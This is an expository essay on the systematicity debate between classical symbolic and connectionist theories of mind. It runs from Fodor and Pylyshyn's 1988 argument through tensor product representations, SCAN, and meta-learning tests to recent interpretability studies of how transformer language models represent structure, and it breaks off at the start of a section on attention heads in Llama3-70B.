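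If understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, thought must be systematic too. The classical theory explains this by holding that related thoughts are built from the same parts. In a network with one node per thought, systematicity would be an accident, because having a node for "John loves Mary" doesn't imply having any other node, such as one for "Mary loves John".

Fodor and Pylyshyn expected animals to think systematically too. An animal without systematic thought might learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, but never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They were "prepared to bet" that animals are not generally like this. The bet is plausible, but they reported no experiments to support it, and their evidence about people consisted of examples they expected readers to recognise.

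The parts must also keep their meanings from one thought to another. Smolensky, a leading connectionist, had suggested that the representation of coffee might differ between a can with coffee, a tree with coffee and a man with coffee. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked how anyone could then reason as follows:

- Turtles are slower than rabbits.
- Rabbits are slower than Ferraris.
- So turtles are slower than Ferraris.

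The conclusion follows only if "slower than" means the same thing every time. Similar meanings aren't enough unless someone can say what kind of similarity would guarantee the conclusion.

Their last argument is about inference. People who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store". The classical machine makes both inferences with the same operation, which copies out one part of an expression joined by "and". A network needs a separate connection for each inference, so nothing in its architecture prevents a mind that can simplify statements with three names but not with two.

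### Why it is not enough to build a systematic network

A connectionist can reply that designers don't have to build networks with gaps. They could require every network with a "John loves Mary" node to have a "Mary loves John" node too.

Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that such networks are possible. But they were asking why all minds are systematic, and the reply only assumes that they are. An explanation needs a mechanism that ensures a brain that develops one capacity also develops the other. The only mechanism they knew of that could produce systematicity throughout a mind was a classical architecture.

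A classical system isn't guaranteed to be systematic either. A programmer could write one with a grammar in which JOHN can come only before LOVES and MARY only after it. It would have structured symbols and structure-sensitive operations, but it couldn't represent the thought that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn recognised that a classical theory could allow such gaps, but said that it would have to be specially designed to do so, whereas one would expect gaps in a network. So their argument shows only that systematicity is less surprising on the classical theory than on the network theory.

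### What the classical theory does not require

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it was a mistake to see the dispute as being about whether the mind contains rules, and said that connectionists made this mistake constantly. Readers often see the dispute this way too, and Rumelhart and McClelland encouraged them to by presenting their network as an alternative to rules stored in the head.

A classical machine must have explicit *data structures*, the expressions that it reads, writes and changes, but its program can be built into its hardware. A machine that writes P whenever it finds "P and Q" need not contain the sentence "if you find 'P and Q', write P". Similarly, in a classical theory of how people understand English, they build explicit representations of the structure of each sentence, but the grammar they use need not be written down anywhere in the brain.

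A universal Turing machine reads written rules, but the machine it simulates may contain no description of its own rules.

A classical machine can't have only explicit rules; at least some must be built into its machinery. If it needed a written rule for applying each of its rules, it would need another for applying that one, and would never get started. Lewis Carroll made this point about logic in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise.

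So the absence of a written rule in the past-tense network was not evidence against the classical theory. The network differed from a classical system because it lacked structured expressions. An explicit rule would have been a problem for connectionism, because a rule is a structured expression that something has to apply, and connectionist networks had neither structured expressions nor a mechanism for applying them.

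Fodor and Pylyshyn dealt in the same way with other features of desktop computers that people wrongly attributed to the theory:

- *One step at a time.* A classical system can carry out many operations on symbols at once. The hundred-step argument shows that the brain doesn't run its programs the way a computer of the 1980s did, which nobody had claimed.
- *No role for chance.* A system can choose between rules by probability, or apply fixed rules to noisy information. Its behaviour will then vary from one occasion to the next.
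- *Fragility.* The storage of each symbol can be spread over a wide area of the brain, so that no small injury destroys it.

People who can't do a task perfectly usually still do something sensible, while the symbolic programs of the time tended to fail completely. Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that this might be a real limit of those models, though they suspected that the programs just weren't very intelligent. They added that connectionist models failed just as awkwardly.

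These replies protect the classical theory but reduce what it predicts. If classical systems can be fast or slow, strict or erratic, and fragile or robust, then most everyday observations about behaviour don't count for or against them. The theory's testable content is in the two conditions, so it has to be tested against facts such as systematicity.

### The dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn's arguments put connectionists in a dilemma. If the representations in a network have no constituent structure, the network can't explain why thought is productive, systematic and coherent. If they do have this structure, and the network's operations depend on it, then the network is a classical system built out of units and connections. It would explain how the brain carries out symbol manipulation, but would not replace symbol manipulation as a theory of thought.

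Pinker and Prince gave names to the two kinds of connectionism involved:

- *Implementational connectionism* treats networks as the machinery that carries out symbolic processes. A network might store a symbol, for example, or match an input against memory, and symbolic rules would still describe correctly what the system does with the results. David Touretzky had already built a network of this kind, which carried out some of the operations of the list-processing language LISP.
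- *Eliminative connectionism* holds that networks will replace symbolic theories. Symbols and rules might survive as a convenient summary, but nothing in the brain would correspond to them.

Implementational and eliminative connectionists disagree about whether the symbolic description is exact. Implementational connectionists think rules relate to neurons as a program relates to a computer's circuits, with both descriptions exact at different levels. For eliminative connectionists, the rule "add *-ed*" is only roughly true, and the network's weights are the real explanation.

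Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to implementational connectionism, but they thought it would disappoint most connectionists. Rocks are made of molecules, but people who study molecules don't claim to have a new theory of geology that does without rocks. If networks matter only as machinery, they may tell us no more about thinking than chemistry or quantum mechanics does, since those also describe what the mind is made of. Fodor and Pylyshyn added that most existing models were clearly meant as theories of thought, because their makers said what the units represented.

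Fodor and Pylyshyn considered two other responses to their objection. One was to accept that mental representations have structure but keep the old idea that thoughts lead to one another by association. The mind would then have structured representations but no operation that used their structure. The other was to limit networks to part of the mind, perhaps to statistical inference, which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks did well. They doubted that much of thinking consists of statistical inference. In their view, the past-tense network did only that, computing how closely the endings of verbs correlate with the endings of their past tenses.

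Pinker and Prince's classification suggests that the dilemma is incomplete. They placed a third, *revisionist* kind of connectionism between the other two. Its networks contain symbols of a sort, but ones that nobody would have thought of without studying networks. Pinker and Prince put the past-tense model mostly in this group, with its triples of features as the new symbols. They also expected even purely implementational work to force changes in symbolic theories, by showing which operations are easy for neurons and which are not. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks might suggest new ideas about thinking, but regarded this as irrelevant to whether the mind is classical.

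The second half of the dilemma is therefore weaker. It assumes that a network with structured representations must have the same kind of structure as expressions on a tape, where the parts are literally present in the whole. Fodor and Pylyshyn's evidence for this was that nobody had shown them another kind of structure, and connectionists soon set out to find one.

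## 1990 to 2025: can neural networks combine parts systematically?

In 1990 Smolensky proposed a kind of structure unlike that of expressions on a tape. He called it the *tensor product representation*.

### Fillers and roles

The state of a network at any moment is a list of numbers, or *vector*, with one activation for each unit. The problem is to make a vector represent a whole whose parts have a definite arrangement.

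*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, 2026) explains the idea with pairs of letters, where A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3. Adding the codes loses the order, because CA (3 + 1) and AC (1 + 3) both give 4. BB also gives 4. For the same reason, the set of active features could not show who loves whom.

Smolensky's solution is to treat the letters as *fillers* and their positions as *roles*, and to give each role a vector of its own. Suppose the first position is [1, 0] and the second is [0, 1]. The network multiplies each filler by its role and adds the results:

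| Pair | First letter | Second letter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA | 3 × [1, 0] = [3, 0] | 1 × [0, 1] = [0, 1] | [3, 1] |
| AC | 1 × [1, 0] = [1, 0] | 3 × [0, 1] = [0, 3] | [1, 3] |

The two pairs now have different codes. In larger networks the fillers are vectors too, and the network multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role, an operation called the tensor product.

To recover a letter, the network multiplies each number in the code by the matching number in the role vector and adds the results. For the first letter of [3, 1], this gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3, which is C. For the second, it gives 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, which is A. A unit in a neural network computes weighted sums like these, so one unit with weights of 1 and 0 can recover the first letter of any pair.

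With these roles, the letters' numbers appear directly in the code, but other roles can mix them together. If the roles are [1, 1] and [1, −1], CA becomes [3, 3] + [1, −1] = [4, 2], and AC becomes [1, 1] + [3, −3] = [4, −2]. Neither code contains a 3 or a 1, but a unit with weights of ½ and ½ still gets 3 from [4, 2], and a unit with weights of ½ and −½ gets 1. The letters can be recovered exactly as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

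A network can also work on such a code without first recovering the letters. With the second set of roles, changing the sign of the second number swaps the letters of any pair, so [4, 2] becomes [4, −2]. This operation depends only on the structure of the pair.

With this method, the code grows with each level of nesting, because the network has to multiply by another role vector to put one structure inside another. If each role vector has ten numbers, a filler of 100 numbers needs a code of 1,000 at the first level and 10,000 at the second. A network of fixed size therefore has to limit the nesting or make some errors.

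### Are the parts really there?

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin objected that the parts of a tensor product are not really present in it. On a tape, "John" is physically part of "John loves Mary", but there is no C in [4, 2]. Someone who knows the roles can calculate that C comes first, but only the activations 4 and 2 affect the next unit. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the parts can't cause anything, and so can't explain why one thought leads to another.

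The vector alone doesn't determine which letters it encodes. If D is 4, then [4, 2] means CA with one set of roles and DB with the other.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder answered that a whole can have parts in more than one way. In *concatenative* structure, such as a written sentence, the parts physically occur in the whole. In *functional* structure, they don't have to, as long as general and reliable procedures can build the whole from the parts and recover the parts from it. Tensor products have functional structure.

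The unit with weights of ½ and ½ shows that the parts can have effects. Its total is 3 whenever C comes first, whatever the second letter is, and 1 if A replaces C. So the first letter makes a difference to what the unit does, which is the ordinary test for a cause. The vector [4, 2] could also mean DB, but this isn't a weakness specific to networks. The same 0s and 1s in a computer's memory can be a number or a letter, depending on the program that reads them. Similarly, the weights that read a vector determine which parts matter. Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that the parts have no effects is therefore hard to defend, although they were right that the parts are not present in the classical way.

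They also made a harder demand. Hadley explains that their argument relies on a principle of *nomological necessity*, meaning that systematicity has to follow from the theory as a matter of law. A designer can build one of Smolensky's tensor product networks to represent both CA and AC, but could also build one that represents only CA. Hadley doubted that any existing connectionist system could meet this standard if Smolensky's didn't. Classical systems have trouble with it too, since Fodor and Pylyshyn had admitted that someone could design a classical system with gaps.

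The two sides never agreed. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) still argued that vectors encoding classical sentence structures don't solve the problem. *On being systematically connectionist* lists several networks offered as answers, and adds that no major defender of the classical view was known to have conceded in print. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* takes the middle position that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but their conclusion survives the counterexamples.

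### Two other replies from 1990

One of those counterexamples was a network built by the philosopher David Chalmers. Its first component learned to compress the structure of a short sentence, such as "John loves Michael", into a pattern over a small group of units, and to unpack the pattern again. The second learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive, "Michael is loved by John", and also succeeded with sentences it had not been trained on. A classical program would have to take out JOHN and MICHAEL and put them back in new places, whereas Chalmers's network changed the whole pattern at once. This is good evidence that an operation can depend on structure without handling the parts one by one. But the sentences came from a tiny vocabulary, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work for a language of realistic size.

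Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, attacked the other half of the dilemma. They accepted that networks implement structured thought, but denied that this makes them irrelevant to psychology. For example, one could add two numbers by repeatedly moving 1 from the second to the first until the second reaches zero. Adding a million to a million this way takes a million rounds, but most people can do the sum in under a second, so the hundred-step limit rules out this method as a theory of how people add. Networks may also do automatically what a classical theorist has to write in by hand. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the change in its weights also makes it more likely to treat gorillas as liking onions, because it represents the two animals with similar patterns. These examples show that the way thought is implemented can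 help us choose between theories of thought, but not that the right theory is non-classical. Chater and Oaksford called such models embryonic.

### How new is a new sentence?

To test networks for systematicity, researchers had to decide which new combinations count. According to *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025), the most useful scale is the one Hadley proposed in 1994.

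Suppose a system has learned from the sentences "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim". Understanding "Mary loves John" requires only *weak* systematicity, because Mary has already appeared as a subject and John as an object. *Quasi-systematicity* extends this to sentences with other sentences inside them. *Strong* systematicity is the ability to understand a word in a new position, such as a name that has appeared only as an object and now appears as a subject. Hadley thought strong systematicity was closest to what people do.

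### Learning to jump twice

The best-known test is SCAN, which the psychologist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni presented at a conference in 2018. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, describe it as a set of 20,910 commands made from only 13 words. The network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
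| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of the recurrent networks then common in machine translation, which read a command word by word and then produce the actions one by one. They held back different commands in different experiments. These are the best average scores on the commands they held back:

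| Commands held back | Correct |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| All commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last experiment, the networks learned "jump" by itself, and learned "run", "walk" and "look" in every kind of combination. Someone who understands "run twice" and knows what "jump" means will understand "jump twice", but the networks almost never did. They managed much better with "turn left" because other training commands, such as "walk left", showed how a left turn combines with other actions.

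Nothing in the training showed the networks that jumping is the same kind of action as walking, and Lake and Baroni acknowledged that this may have made the task too obscure. So they added some combinations with "jump" to the training. With eight combinations added, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The networks could generalise, but only gradually, and not as if they had learned a rule for "twice" that applies to any action.

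Even the networks' successes were odd. For example, one that had mostly learned "turn left" carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on the simpler "jump right and turn left".

SCAN is a weaker test of systematicity than it seems. According to Vegner and colleagues, the excellent score on random commands requires only weak systematicity, since the training examples very probably include every part in every position. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that even the other experiments do not necessarily test strong generalisation. Vegner and colleagues take its results to mean that simple modelling tricks can produce high scores without structured representations. The 2018 failures are good evidence about the ordinary recurrent networks of the time, but not about neural networks in general.

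### Practising on invented languages

In their work on SCAN, Lake and Baroni suggested that networks might discover general rules if they practised on many different tasks with similar rules. Five years later they tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023). A network trained on SCAN learns one language, in which "jump" always means the same thing. The 2023 network was instead trained on 100,000 exercises, each with its own tiny invented language. Because a word means something else in the next exercise, memorising its meaning doesn't help, and the network has to work out the meanings from the examples in each exercise. This is *meta-learning*, or learning to learn.

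The network was a very small standard transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. In each exercise it received up to 14 study examples and a question in a single input. After training, Lake and Baroni froze the weights, so the network could not adjust them to a new language.

They also taught one such language to people. The phrases stand for rows of coloured circles, and the language has seven words:

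- Four words each stand for one colour. *Dax* is red, *wif* is green and *lug* is blue.
- *Fep* repeats the word before it three times, so *dax fep* is red, red, red.
- *Blicket* puts a copy of the word before it on each side of the word after it, so *wif blicket dax* is green, red, green.
- *Kiki* swaps whatever comes before it with whatever comes after it, so *dax kiki lug* is blue, red.

In *wif blicket dax kiki lug*, *blicket* applies first and gives green, red, green. *Kiki* then moves the blue circle to the front, which gives blue, green, red, green. The fourth colour word, *zup*, appeared in the examples only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN, so participants had to work out how to combine it with the others.

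Lake and Baroni analysed the answers of 25 people recruited online, who could look at the examples while answering ten new questions. The participants gave exactly the right row of circles 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the examples. Many of their mistakes followed a pattern, such as giving one circle for each word, as if *fep* were a colour.

The best of ten trained networks got every question right when it gave its most probable answer, and 82.4% right when it drew answers at random according to their probabilities. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with an ordinary network that had no added symbolic machinery.

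The perfect score is more impressive than the close match between 82.4% and 80.7%. The match means less than it seems to because Lake and Baroni had trained the network to make the kinds of mistakes people make, at roughly the same rate.

The same method also nearly solved the "jump" problem in SCAN, cutting a transformer's error rate on the "jump" combinations from 99.27% to 0.22%. But the network still got all of SCAN's longer sequences wrong. Lake and Baroni concluded that their method works when a new task resembles the training exercises, but does not by itself enable a network to handle kinds of task it has never practised.

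### What the critics found

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) questioned how new the test languages were. They looked at the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check the network during training. Languages that differ only in their words and colours have the same rules. When Woydt and colleagues ignored these differences, 179 of the 200 languages used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training. The network might therefore have learned to recognise familiar sets of rules and fill in new words and colours.

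This criticism doesn't apply to the language that people learned, because Lake and Baroni had made sure that no training exercise matched it, even with different words and colours. The network's perfect score on that language therefore can't come from training on the same set of rules, though the language's individual rules are still of the same general type as those in training.

Woydt and colleagues also ran the network ten times on every question, and on its worst language it succeeded only 41% of the time. The examples for that language included several for a word meaning "three times" but only one for a word meaning "twice", and the network kept treating the word for "twice" as if it meant "three times". The network's training to imitate human mistakes doesn't explain this, because Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits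 of meta-learned neural networks*, found that five different models, including one that had seen only correct answers, scored between 37% and 42% on the same language.

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) asked new questions in the language that people had learned. They tried each of 100 random phrases with every assignment of words to colours, which should not affect whether the answer is right. The network that had learned only from correct answers was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

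They closely examined one of these failures, which in the words above would be *dax blicket zup kiki zup fep*. The network often got this phrase wrong, although it was right on *zup blicket zup kiki zup fep*, which has the same structure. They compared this to understanding "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne". The comparison exaggerates a little, because the answer to the second phrase is six circles of the same colour, so the network could get it right without knowing the order. But the network got the first phrase right 62% of the time when *zup* was green and 16% when it was yellow, which is hard to reconcile with following a rule.

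Goodale and Mascarenhas report that Lake suggested, in private correspondence, that they shuffle the order of the study examples in case the network had trouble with one particular order. Shuffling raised accuracy from 70% to 86%, counting a second possible reading of the phrase as correct. They replied that a systematic learner shouldn't depend on the order of its examples.

The network also learned only the kinds of rule it had been trained on. Its training included words for repeating something two to eight times, but it could not learn a word for repeating something nine times or for leaving it unchanged. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any words for "four times", it could not reliably learn one, even though its training had included words for three and five.

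Lake and Baroni could accept many of these failures, since they had said that the method would not extend to kinds of rule the network had not practised. The tests by Willkomm and colleagues are harder to answer because some cover only what the network had practised. Willkomm and colleagues trained their own copy of the network, which got 95.2% on the 200 set-aside languages. Its accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word questions to 64.5% on eight-word questions, though both lengths occurred in training.

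In the most revealing test, Willkomm and colleagues gave the network a language with one word that reverses the order of its arguments and another that keeps it. The examples showed both words, separately and together, and the network reproduced every example correctly. The researchers then tested it on phrases that contained three of these words, alternating between the two, and on the inner and outer parts of each phrase separately. Depending on the order of the rules, the network got both parts right in 98.8% or 100% of cases, but the whole phrase right in only 0% or 2.6%. It usually answered as if all three words were the reversing word.

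This is close to a direct test of systematicity, since the network could do each step but not both together. Willkomm and colleagues think the network puts new words into familiar patterns without discovering the rules behind them. They didn't give the same phrases to people, so nobody yet knows how much people's performance would fall too. People would probably make some mistakes, but it would be surprising if they solved both halves almost perfectly and never solved the whole.

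In *Compositional-ARC* (2025), other researchers apply the same training method to puzzles about the arrangement of shapes. Willkomm and colleagues point out that these results also depended on practice, because leaving two-step combinations out of the training cut accuracy on three-step ones from 87% to 21%.

### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

These tests measure what a network does. Vegner and colleagues call this *behavioural* systematicity and distinguish it from *representational* systematicity, which concerns the network's internal representations. A network is representationally systematic if its representations of "Ann sees Bill" and "Bill sees Ann" use the same representation of Ann in different roles.

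Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the difference with a language that has only four sentences, which might be "Ann sees Ann", "Ann sees Bill", "Bill sees Ann" and "Bill sees Bill". A mind could store all four as a list, with no separate representation of Ann, and its behaviour would be perfectly systematic. But the list, like a network with one node per thought, wouldn't explain why no speaker of the language knew only three of the sentences.

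Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument depends on representational systematicity. They never denied that a network could behave systematically, so systematic behavior alone is not a counterexample. To refute them, someone would have to show that a network behaves systematically and that its representations lack the structure they thought necessary. The 2023 scores could not have shown this even if they had been perfect on every test.

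The critics' results are limited in a similar way. They undermine the claim that one training method produces systematic behaviour, but a network can fail a test even though it has the right representations. Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) in which the researchers could read the separate components of a task from a transformer's activations, but the network didn't use them on new kinds of combination. Researchers who find a structure inside a network therefore also have to show that the network relies on it.

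Smolensky's vectors complicate the argument further because they are systematic but not classical representations. The codes for AC and CA use the same vector for C, but neither contains a separate symbol C. If a network worked this way, Fodor and Pylyshyn would be right that thought needs structured representations but wrong that they must be structured like symbols on a tape. McCoy and colleagues have looked for such codes in networks that nobody designed to have them, including language models.

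Lake and Baroni attribute their network's systematicity to its training, not its architecture. Fodor and Pylyshyn would reply that this leaves the systematicity of human minds unexplained, because a mind with less practice could have gaps. But practice would explain it if every child got enough of the right kind. Lake and Baroni point out that children aren't born with an adult's ability to combine functions, and that children get better at learning words as they grow up. They also admit that no child practises on thousands of invented grammars. The people in their experiment learned the language of coloured circles in about 23 minutes, but they had been combining words in their own language since childhood, so the experiment can't show how much of their skill came from practice.

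## 2017 to 2026: how a language model computes, and whether it manipulates symbols

Large language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Whether such a model manipulates symbols depends on how it turns input text into output text, so it helps to follow a very short text through one.

### From text to vectors

A separate program first cuts the text into *tokens* from a fixed vocabulary. Most tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, so "Dogs jump." becomes three tokens. The model then looks up each token in a table that lists a vector for every item in the vocabulary. Training sets the numbers in this table, along with all the model's other weights. In the seven language models that McCoy and colleagues studied, a vector has between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers.

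The model also has to keep track of word order. Some transformers add a position vector to each token's vector. Others, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS, use the positions to adjust the comparisons between tokens in the next step.

### Attention

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with *attention*, which adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector. The model multiplies each vector by three grids of weights to get three shorter vectors: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a file, and the value like the file's contents. The formula is:

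Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row for each token, and *d* is the number of entries in a key. QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of query and key by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with *d*. *Softmax* turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to each score and dividing each result by their total. Multiplying by V then gives a weighted average of the values. A language model leaves later tokens out of the calculation because it has to predict them.

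Suppose the text is "Dogs jump" and the model is updating the vector for "jump", whose query is [1, 2, 0, 1]. Each key has four entries, so √d is 2.

| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | [0, 2, 1, 0] | 4 | 2 | 0.88 | [1, 3] |
| jump | [1, 0, 3, −1] | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | [2, −1] |

The score for "Dogs" is 1 × 0 + 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 4. Softmax raises *e* to the powers 2 and 0, which gives 7.39 and 1, and divides each by their sum to get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The result for "jump" is 0.88 × [1, 3] + 0.12 × [2, −1] = [1.12, 2.52]. Most of it comes from "Dogs", so the vector for "jump" now carries information about what is jumping.

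A layer does many such calculations in parallel, called *heads*, each with its own weights. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) compare attention to the memory addressing of symbolic programs, because information at one position can direct the model to another. But an address in the kind of list Newell and Simon used leads to exactly one cell, while a head gets a blend of values. The blend can come very close to a single value. If the scaled scores in the example differed by 10 instead of 2, "Dogs" would get 99.995% of the weight.

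### Predicting the next token

The model uses another grid of weights to bring the result of attention back to full length, then adds it to the token's existing vector. A *feed-forward layer*, a small network with hidden units much like those of the 1980s, then processes each vector separately, and the model adds its output to the vector as well. The model repeats attention and the feed-forward step in every layer.

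To predict the next token, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score based on the final vector of the last token, then uses softmax to convert the scores into probabilities. If the vocabulary were only "over", a full stop and "piano", with scores of 3, 2 and −1, their probabilities would be 72%, 27% and 1%. The program picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

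In training, the model makes such predictions on existing text. The error for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the next token was "over", the error is 0.33, and if it was "piano", the error is 4.33. Backpropagation then changes all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes rules of grammar or logic into the weights. According to Griffiths and colleagues, developers now routinely train models on trillions of tokens, and then train them further to follow instructions and to reason step by step in text.

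### Tokens outside, vectors inside

A language model's input and output are made of discrete tokens, and there is no token halfway between "Dogs" and "jump". Inside the model everything is a vector, and a slightly different vector is always possible.

Language models manipulate symbols in a weak sense, since they take in and return strings of tokens. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn set two conditions on the representations between input and output. Those representations must have meaningful parts, and the operations on them must depend on how the parts are arranged.

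A transformer seems to meet the condition about parts more easily than the networks of the 1980s did, because it keeps a separate vector for each token. Its representation of "John loves Mary" includes a vector for "John". But after one round of attention, the vector for "Mary" also contains information from "John" and "loves".

Fodor and Pylyshyn explained in a footnote what it would take for physical states to encode the structure of symbolic expressions. A rule must map expressions to physical states so that the state for "P and Q" consists of the states for P and for Q in the same physical relation, whatever P and Q are. The rule must also apply to its own results, so in "(A and B) and C", the state for "A and B" must stand in the same relation to the state for C as the state for A does to the state for B. Nobody builds such a rule into a transformer, so a model could only have learned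 it in training, and researchers have to look for it in the model's vectors.

### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

McCoy and colleagues looked for a rule of this kind using DISCOVER, a method that tests whether a network's vectors fit Smolensky's scheme. The scheme multiplies each filler (such as a word) by a role (such as its position) and adds up the products.

1. The researchers choose possible fillers and roles. For the list Q M Z, these might be the letters and their positions.
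2. They fit an equation, W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b, to the network's vectors. The *f*s and *r*s are vectors for the fillers and roles, ⊗ is the tensor product, and W and b stretch, turn and shift the result.
3. They replace the network's vectors with the ones the equation gives, and let the rest of the network finish the task. If the answers are still right, the equation has captured what the network needed.

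The equation can easily fail, so the method doesn't find structure wherever anyone looks for it. McCoy and colleagues trained ten networks to reverse lists of letters. When the roles were positions counted from both ends of the list, the equation kept at least 99.98% of the answers right for every network. When the roles were positions counted only from the left, it did poorly. They also tried the scheme from Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network, in which a letter's role is the pair of letters on either side of it. That scheme did worse than counting from both ends, although it had 729 roles and the other had 21. An equation that ignored position failed for reversing lists but worked for networks that sort letters alphabetically, where the original order makes no difference.

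The researchers then turned to seven language models: Gemma 3, GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. They studied the vector for the full stop at the end of a list or sentence, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all the preceding words from that one vector. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right, whether it received the model's vector or the equation's. For more complicated sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar. The full stop's vector seems to contain mostly which word came where, and less about the sentence's grammar.

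Because the decoder was a separate network, these results don't show that the language models use the structure themselves. McCoy and colleagues therefore did a larger experiment with GPT-OSS. They replaced its vectors for every part of the problem, at every layer, and let GPT-OSS produce the answer. There were six tasks in four domains:

- *Arithmetic*: working out 7 + −6 × 3.
- *Logic*: choosing a conclusion that follows from two premises.
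- *Computer code*: predicting the output of a short Python program.
- *Language*: putting a sentence into the passive, into the present tense or into the form of a question.

The best equation used roles specific to each task, such as "adjective describing the object", and let each token's vector also include all the earlier tokens. When vectors from this equation replaced GPT-OSS's own, its accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points. Before the replacement, it had scored 76% on logic and at least 94% on the other tasks.

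### Editing a sentence inside the model

A good overall fit doesn't show that the parts have effects of their own. To test this, McCoy and colleagues subtracted the equation's vector for one pairing of filler and role from GPT-OSS's real vectors and added the vector for another. If the model uses these parts, it should behave as if it had received a different input. These are some of the edits and how often they had exactly the predicted effect:

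| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Change 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, so that the answer is −34 and not −14 | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists" | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause, such as "who the painter advised", from one noun to another | 95.8% |
| Move a phrase such as "near the gardener" from one noun to another | 89.2% |

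The average over all 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. Moving a relative clause is a demanding test because the verb inside the clause may have to change from singular to plural. GPT-OSS usually made that change. Edits that followed word order but ignored sentence structure mostly failed.

The edits also showed that a word's identity is mostly in its own vector, while its role is spread across the sentence. Editing that vector alone was almost enough to replace the word, but to move the word to a new role, the researchers had to edit the vectors for other tokens too.

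These experiments answer Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that the parts of a tensor product have no effects. In GPT-OSS, changing a part changes the model's output in the way expected for that part. But the parts are not present in the vector the way "John" is present in a written sentence, because changing one changes every number in the vector.

### Combinations the equation had not seen

GPT-OSS could still have a separate code for every pairing, so that its code for "polite, describing the object" shares nothing with its code for "polite, describing the subject". This would resemble the network with one node per thought that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. To test for this, McCoy and colleagues left out some pairings, such as the letter C in third place, when they fitted the equation, and then used it on inputs that contained them.

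If the codes were unrelated, the other pairings would give no clue to the missing ones, and the best strategy would be to assign the leftover fillers to the empty roles at random. Three missing pairings can be filled in six ways, so the equation would be right one time in six. It did much better than chance for all seven language models' full stops and for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. This is strong evidence of representational systematicity, which behavioural tests such as SCAN cannot provide.

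These pairings were new only to the equation. Most of them were presumably in GPT-OSS's training data, so the test doesn't show how the model handles a word in a position where that word never appeared in training. Other researchers have found that networks trained on sentences in which "hedgehog" is only ever the subject often make mistakes when it is the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop well-structured vectors only for the combinations in its training data. If so, a network could have the right kind of representations and still fail to generalise.

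They also acknowledge that they chose the roles by hand, that several related schemes would fit equally well, and that the method describes finished vectors without explaining how a network builds or uses them. A short conventional program could do all the tasks perfectly, which isn't true of most of what people do with language. The fillers and roles were also all simple. Tensor products can put one structure inside another, but these experiments didn't look for that, so they didn't test Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement that the rule apply to its own results.

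### Attention heads that act on variables

Fodor and Pylyshyn's other condition concerns operations, so testing it requires evidence about what a model does with its vectors. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) provide some for Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

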